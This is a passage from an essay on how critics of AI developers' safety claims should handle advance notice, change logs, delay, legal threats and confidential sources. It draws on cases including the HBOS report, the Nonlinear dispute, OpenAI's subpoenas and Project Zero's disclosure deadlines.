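3. If you accuse the company of wrongdoing, add the accusation as a neutral question. FINRA's rule covers only a factual check, so it would leave this out.
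4. Set the deadline in the company's working hours. One working day is enough for names, dates and quotations, and a few days for questions that send engineers to their records. Publish earlier if the company confirms that it has found no errors.
5. Change a fact when the company supplies evidence. Before changing the conclusion, write down why and show the reason to the person who holds the first draft.
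6. Publish a log of the changes with the critique, and keep the drafts for three years.

The log should include requests that the critic refused, because otherwise readers can't see what the developer was trying to achieve. It should also include the critic's own changes of mind after a conversation in which the developer requested nothing. An invented example might look like this:

| Passage | What the developer asked for | Evidence it gave | What the critic did |
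|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model tested | A correction | A public release note | Corrected it |
| "The company ran no long tests" | Deletion | A confidential record, which the critic saw | Changed it to "published no long tests" and noted that private ones exist |
| "This evidence is weak" | "Limited" in place of "weak" | None | Refused |
| Doubt about a staff survey | Nothing | An explanation by phone | Removed the doubt and summarised the explanation |

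These four rows let a reader see that the developer corrected one real mistake, made one fair point that outsiders can't check, and tried once to soften the language. The last row matters most for detecting capture, because without it the doubt would have disappeared unnoticed.

METR's pairs of reviews and GAO's disclosures already provide much of the information that a log of changes would. A log takes less effort than a second review and covers smaller changes. If METR had kept one for the Frontier Risk Report, it could have listed the minor edits it made after the courtesy draft and grouped the removed details into broad categories.

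A critic who expects to publish every change may write a milder first draft, and the log won't show that softening. No rule about drafts can fix this, but comparing critics who depend on a developer with critics who don't would help. If bloggers with no access keep raising a problem that the evaluators inside the company never mention, the evaluators have either seen something reassuring or stopped asking about it, and they should say which.

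If a developer proves that it did run a test, a log that repeats the original accusation in full would spread the error that the check caught. The log need only record that the critic withdrew one allegation about the company's testing after seeing its records.

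## What advance notice costs in delay, pre-emption and legal risk

Giving notice has drawbacks even for a critic who refuses every request to soften a finding. It delays publication, and in the meantime the developer can respond publicly before the finding appears, call a lawyer or look for the employee who talked. Critics can reduce each of these problems, but some of the remedies conflict.

### Maxwellisation and the HBOS report

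British public inquiries usually show people any draft criticism of them and let them respond before publishing it. Lawyers call this Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court in the early 1970s over a government report that had declared him unfit to run a public company. He lost, but officials adopted the practice to avoid similar cases. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Maxwellisation review and guidelines published* (2016), people can get a chance to respond to the draft even when they have already answered the substance of the criticism.

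The best-known example of delay is the report by two British financial regulators on HBOS, a bank that failed in 2008. Maxwellisation took about 14 months, and the report came out seven years after the failure, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee commissions Maxwellisation*. 35 people and their lawyers had sent in 1,425 comments by July 2015. Allen & Overy's *Maxwellisation critiquing the critics* describes how a member of the review team analysed each comment and passed the more contentious issues to a group of senior officials.

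Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq war had a similar reputation. It began in 2009 and finished its public hearings in February 2011, but did not publish its report until July 2016. Maxwellisation caused only part of this delay, because the inquiry also spent years negotiating with the government over which of Tony Blair's messages to George W. Bush it could publish. Chilcot defended the process in August 2015, saying it had uncovered government documents that the inquiry had never received, some of which raised new issues.

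In March 2016 the House of Commons Treasury Committee commissioned a review, published that December, from a team of barristers led by Andrew Green, who had himself written an official report on HBOS. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Green and his co-author Fraser Campbell said that only one of the ten financial reports they examined, the one on why HBOS failed, had a seriously disproportionate delay.

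Green had not audited the report, but he suspected that the trouble began before anyone saw a draft. The regulators had shown people the criticisms but not the documents behind them, and later had to release 71 documents to people who argued that they couldn't answer without them. The replies also made more work for the regulators. Some were long and repetitive, and people ignored the template. After reading them, the regulators strengthened some criticisms and criticised new people, so they needed a second round of replies.

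The review concluded that the law requires only a fair opportunity to respond to a criticism before publication, and that someone who had that opportunity in an interview doesn't need another. Green said it was a mistake for an inquiry to promise at the outset to show a draft to everyone it criticises. He thought 21 days was generally long enough to respond, and the review listed six financial reports that had allowed one to three weeks. Ashurst, a law firm, objected that a strict timetable could be unfair. Stricter rules for formal inquiries had done more damage, and Robert Francis, who led the inquiry into poor care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, said following them added about six months.

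Ten of the 12 report authors who had used the process and gave evidence found it helpful, and Green saw little sign of lawyers using it to dilute criticism. But these authors were judging their own reports, and someone who has been talked out of a criticism may believe it was wrong. Still, the evidence is more favourable to the process than the HBOS report's reputation would suggest.

A critic of an AI developer can avoid most of what went wrong with HBOS by asking questions during the research instead of saving them for the end. The final letter then needs to cover only what the developer has not yet had a chance to answer. The critic should identify the public documents behind each allegation, set a length limit for replies, and allow a second round only for an allegation that has become more serious.

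### How long a model lasts

Scientific journals also use advance notice. *Nature* asks anyone submitting a formal critique of one of its papers to send it to the paper's authors first and include the correspondence. If the critique passes the journal's checks, the authors can usually publish a reply alongside it. Contacting the authors first can clear up misunderstandings, but it adds a stage to an already slow process.

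In 2009 Rick Trebino, a physicist at Georgia Tech, wrote a satirical account, in 123 steps, of spending more than a year trying to publish a short comment on another team's paper. Trebino had a grievance, but David Allison and three colleagues made a similar complaint in *Nature* in 2016. They had tried to get more than 25 errors in published papers corrected, and stopped because it took too much time. In both cases, the journals caused much of the delay. A critic who publishes independently can adopt *Nature*'s first step, writing to the authors, without letting anyone delay the criticism until a reply is ready.

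A year's delay may be tolerable for a physics paper that people will cite for decades, but AI models don't last that long. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex the following February. If a developer replaces a model after six months, a week's notice takes up about 4% of the model's time as the current version, and a month takes up about 16%. The nine weeks METR spent on its May 2026 review would take up about a third. A delay as long as the one for HBOS would last longer than two such models in a row.

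These percentages probably understate how much a delay matters, because many people decide whether to adopt a model soon after its release. Delay matters less for safety claims that outlast a model. The ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's safety policy could apply to every later model until the company rewrote it, so a critic lost little by waiting a few days.

A critic can split a critique that contains both kinds of claim. They can immediately publish an argument that a system card gives too little evidence, and hold back an accusation about what the company did internally until it has had a chance to respond. Publishing the first part warns the developer that more is coming, so the critic should save all the evidence beforehand.

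### Changes made before the story appears

In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, whose rules allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. After Reuters sent questions, Meta removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children. It confirmed the document was genuine but called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Reuters published on 14 August, reporting both the old rules and their removal. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day.

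Children benefited from the early change, so a quick fix is not always a defeat for the critic. Reuters also lost little, because it had the document. If it had relied only on an employee's memory, Meta could have truthfully replied that its rules by then did not allow such conversations.

Two weeks later Reuters reported that Meta's services hosted flirtatious chatbots imitating Taylor Swift and other celebrities without their permission. Meta deleted about a dozen of them shortly before the article appeared, so readers could not find those chatbots.

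Critics should save dated copies of the relevant web pages before writing to a developer, and these copies are most convincing when somebody else holds them. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores pages on servers that neither side controls, so the company can't easily suggest that the critic forged them. If a website blocks such archives, the critic can save the page and ask someone else to do the same.

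A model's behaviour is harder to preserve. The critic should record the exact model version, the date, the settings and the full exchange, and repeat the test several times because answers vary. A second person should also run it before the letter goes out, because the problem may be impossible to reproduce afterwards. The published critique can then give the date of the test and say that the company changed the model after receiving questions. A present-tense claim such as "the model gives dangerous advice" might be false by the time anyone reads it.

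Archives don't stop a developer from telling its own version first. Helen Lewis, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, has warned that subjects sometimes ask for more time to reply and then break the story themselves by denying it. Justice Alito similarly pre-empted a ProPublica story, though he hadn't asked for more time. A critic should have the piece ready to publish before sending the letter, and tell the developer that a public response will end the notice period. The developer may still publish first, but only by an hour or two.

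### The Nonlinear dispute

Nonlinear was a small organisation that helped people start AI safety charities. In early 2023 two of its founders applied to visit the offices of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. Ben Pace, who managed the offices, heard that former Nonlinear employees felt mistreated but were afraid to say so. He investigated for about six months and published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023) on 7 September. It reported that two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe, had experienced very low pay, isolation and intimidation. Nonlinear disputed much of it.

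Pace told Nonlinear about the planned post less than a week before publication, sent a list of concerns and spoke to the founders for about three hours. The founders said some claims were exaggerated or made up, and asked for a week to gather evidence. Pace and his colleague Oliver Habryka refused. As the date approached, Nonlinear threatened to sue for defamation if the post went up without that delay. Pace published on schedule and included a paraphrase of Nonlinear's side that one of its founders had called a good summary.

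In *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023), Pace explained that Alice and Chloe expected Nonlinear to retaliate quietly, for example by advising their employers to fire them. They also feared that a weak post would expose them without persuading anyone. Pace had spent about 320 hours becoming confident in the general picture, but still expected to have some details wrong. He wanted the accusations discussed openly, and leaned towards sharing negative information because he believed Nonlinear had tried to keep it from spreading.

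Another reason Habryka gave was that a source is especially vulnerable after the organisation receives the draft but before it is published, because she can't yet show her employer or friends a public post explaining why someone is pressuring her. Several sources had also prepared for a particular publication date.

That December a writer called TracingWoodgrains argued in *Effective Aspersions* (2023) that Pace should have waited. Lightcone's staff had spent close to a thousand hours on the investigation, but only five people were present for many of the most alarming incidents. Three of them were Nonlinear's founders, who got one three-hour call after Pace had set the publication date. Interviews with other people could not have replaced their evidence.

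Some of the mistakes were easy to check. Pace's post put Nonlinear's staff and interns at about seven, while Nonlinear said it had employed 21 people. The day before publication, an outsider, Spencer Greenberg, saw the draft and reported several errors, some of which Pace corrected. Two hours before publication, he sent messages that contested a claim about whether the founders had fetched food for Alice when she was ill. Lightcone decided it was too late to change the post. The messages were incomplete evidence, and people later disagreed about what they proved.

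TracingWoodgrains also asked three journalists about an anonymous version of the dilemma, which Habryka had helped word. Katie Herzog would have delayed publication. Jesse Singal would have pressed the group for specific evidence, which it should have been able to produce fairly quickly, but would not have let it delay indefinitely. Lewis would have been very wary of promising sources a publication date, but thought the request for more time was a judgement call. Herzog and Singal employed TracingWoodgrains, though none of the three knew which dispute they were discussing.

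The case for waiting a few more days is strong. Pace was still learning of errors on the last day, so he had good reason to expect more of them. Habryka later wrote that he leaned slightly towards thinking they should have waited. The sources' fear was a good reason to keep any extension short, but Nonlinear already knew about the post and could probably guess who the sources were.

But a week might not have settled much. Nonlinear published its full reply, *Nonlinear's Evidence* (2023), three months later. The reply called Pace's post well-intentioned but mostly based on complaints from two of Nonlinear's 21 employees. Kaufman, who had proposed that critics run their posts by organisations, suggested a better test for such cases. The critic can ask for proof on the few points where the organisation thinks the draft is most clearly wrong, and allow more time only if the proof is good. Critics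 should also promise their sources a warning before publication rather than a fixed publication date.

### Legal threats and OpenAI's subpoenas

Nonlinear could threaten to sue before publication only because Pace had told it about the post. Such a threat may lead a critic to drop a true accusation, but it may also come from someone who sincerely expects a false one to harm them. Habryka took Nonlinear's threat as intimidation, whereas *Effective Aspersions* defends it as a legitimate response from people who believed they had proof. A critic threatened this way can ask which sentences the developer considers false and what evidence it has. An answer would give the critic useful information, and the threat looks weaker if the developer doesn't provide one.

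Cautious wording offers less protection than many forum writers assume. *Effective Aspersions* points out that under American law, people who repeat a defamatory claim can be liable even if they name its source and say they don't believe it. California and many other states have laws that let defendants ask a judge early on to dismiss a weak case about public speech, and in California a defendant who wins can usually recover legal fees. Critics should find a lawyer before sending a serious accusation, because finding one at two days' notice is much harder.

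Companies can also put legal pressure on critics who never gave notice. In 2025 OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit over its planned restructuring to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, including Encode and the Midas Project, according to NBC News. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said OpenAI had demanded his group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the restructuring.

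Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's case in court. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups opposing its restructuring and whether they were coordinating with Musk, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them. Kwon's explanation is more convincing for the questions about Musk than for the requests for messages about a state AI safety law. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

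OpenAI sent these subpoenas because of a lawsuit and public campaigning, not because someone had shown it a draft. The groups could not have avoided them by keeping their criticism secret until publication, so the subpoenas are not a drawback of giving notice, though they are relevant to how a company might treat someone who does.

The subpoenas also show a risk in keeping thorough records. Saved drafts help readers and auditors detect capture, but a court may order a critic to hand them over. Critics can reduce this risk by leaving sources' names out of drafts and change logs from the start. They should not delete files once a lawsuit seems likely, because courts can punish people for destroying evidence.

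### Confidential sources

If only four people attended a meeting, asking the company about something said there narrows the possible sources to four. Some organisations also give each employee a slightly different version of a sensitive document, so that a quoted sentence reveals whose copy leaked. Employees suspected of leaking risk being fired. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had only shared a harmless document with outside researchers to get their feedback.

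The source usually knows better than the critic which details are dangerous, so the critic should show the source the questions before sending them to the company. The critic should also paraphrase leaked documents instead of quoting them, and try to find the same facts elsewhere. For example, the critic might learn from a former employee or a public job advertisement that a safety team had shrunk.

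Lewis said she could imagine warning a source before publishing if the source needed to stay somewhere else or watch for hacking. A critic of an AI company could do the same before sending the letter, because the company may start looking for the source that day. The source might also want to report the problem first to a recipient covered by SB 53's whistleblower protections.

Sometimes any question to the developer would put the source at risk. If the evidence is strong and the source agrees, the critic can then publish the allegation without asking and tell readers why. If the evidence is weak, the critic should leave it out, because the risk to the source doesn't make the allegation more likely to be true.

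### Project Zero's deadline

Computer security researchers have long dealt with companies that keep asking for more time. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used products, privately reports each flaw to the company responsible and gives it 90 days to fix the problem. If the company misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details. If the company meets it, the team normally waits until 30 days after the fix so that people can install it. The deadline is only seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using.

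In January 2015, Microsoft asked Google to withhold details of a Windows flaw until Microsoft released a fix on the 13th. Google's 90-day disclosure deadline expired on the 11th, and Google published the details that day. Microsoft complained that this put its customers at risk. The following month, Google's Project Zero team began allowing up to 14 extra days for companies that have a fix scheduled within that time.

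A fixed date limits stalling because a company gains nothing by arguing about it. The researcher doesn't have to decide whether each excuse is sincere, and can treat friendly and hostile companies the same way. After the Windows case, other companies had good reason to believe that Project Zero would keep its deadlines. The later extension did not undermine that belief, because Project Zero set the extension's length in advance.

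Critics of safety claims should set a fixed publication date, as security researchers do, but give developers less than 90 days' notice. Security researchers wait because publishing a flaw can help attackers harm the public before engineers have written a fix. Criticism of a safety claim usually doesn't help attackers, and while it is delayed, people may go on relying on a false claim.

Some discoveries reveal both a dangerous method and a mistaken safety claim. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a model give detailed help with a biological weapon, although its system card describes the safeguards as robust. The researcher should report the method privately and keep it secret for as long as it remains dangerous. But they can tell the public much sooner that the safeguards failed, without explaining how, if saying so would not help anyone find the method.

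Project Zero began testing a similar approach in July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the affected company and product and says when the 90 days will end, but gives no technical details. A critic could likewise announce that they have questioned a company about a particular system card and will publish on a stated day. This would make it harder for the company to get the criticism dropped quietly. The announcement shouldn't repeat any accusation the critic hasn't yet checked.

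### When notice is worth its cost

A critic can compare these costs with the expected benefit. Notice is worth giving when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *D* + *S*

Here *p* is the chance that the draft contains a material error, *q* is the chance that the developer's reply would catch it, and *H* is the harm the error would do if published. *D* is the loss caused by the delay. *S* is the expected loss from suppression, which is the chance that notice leads the critic to drop or severely weaken a sound criticism, multiplied by the value of that criticism.

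This example uses invented numbers. A false accusation does 100 units of harm, a sound criticism is worth 100 units, and a week's delay does 2 units of harm. One critic argues from public documents that a system card's evidence doesn't support its conclusion. The other infers from indirect signs that a company skipped a safeguard.

| | Public documents | Inferred private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a material error | 5% | 30% |
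| Chance that a reply catches it | 30% | 60% |
| Harm of the error | 100 | 100 |
| **Expected benefit of notice** | **1.5** | **18** |
| Cost of one week's delay | 2 | 2 |
| Expected loss from suppression | 1% of 100 = 1 | 5% of 100 = 5 |
| **Expected cost of notice** | **3** | **7** |
| **Net result** | **−1.5** | **+11** |

With these numbers, the first critic should not wait a week. Giving less than two days' notice would still be worthwhile if the developer could catch as many errors in that time as in a week. The second critic could wait about six weeks before the harm from delay cancelled the benefit, although most of the useful answers would probably arrive much earlier.

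The formula leaves out the chance that the developer will correct its own claim, which was the main benefit in METR's exchanges with Anthropic. If the first critic thought there was a 10% chance of a correction worth 20 units, that would add 2 units to the benefit and make a week's notice worthwhile after all. The formula also leaves out harm to sources, which a critic should count against giving notice.

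The result for the second critic depends heavily on the risk of suppression. If that risk were 20% instead of 5%, perhaps because the critic had no lawyer and the company had a history of threats, the expected loss would be 22 units and the benefit still 18. Above the break-even point of 16%, the critic would do better to get the evidence checked by someone outside the company, publish without warning, and invite the developer to reply the same day.
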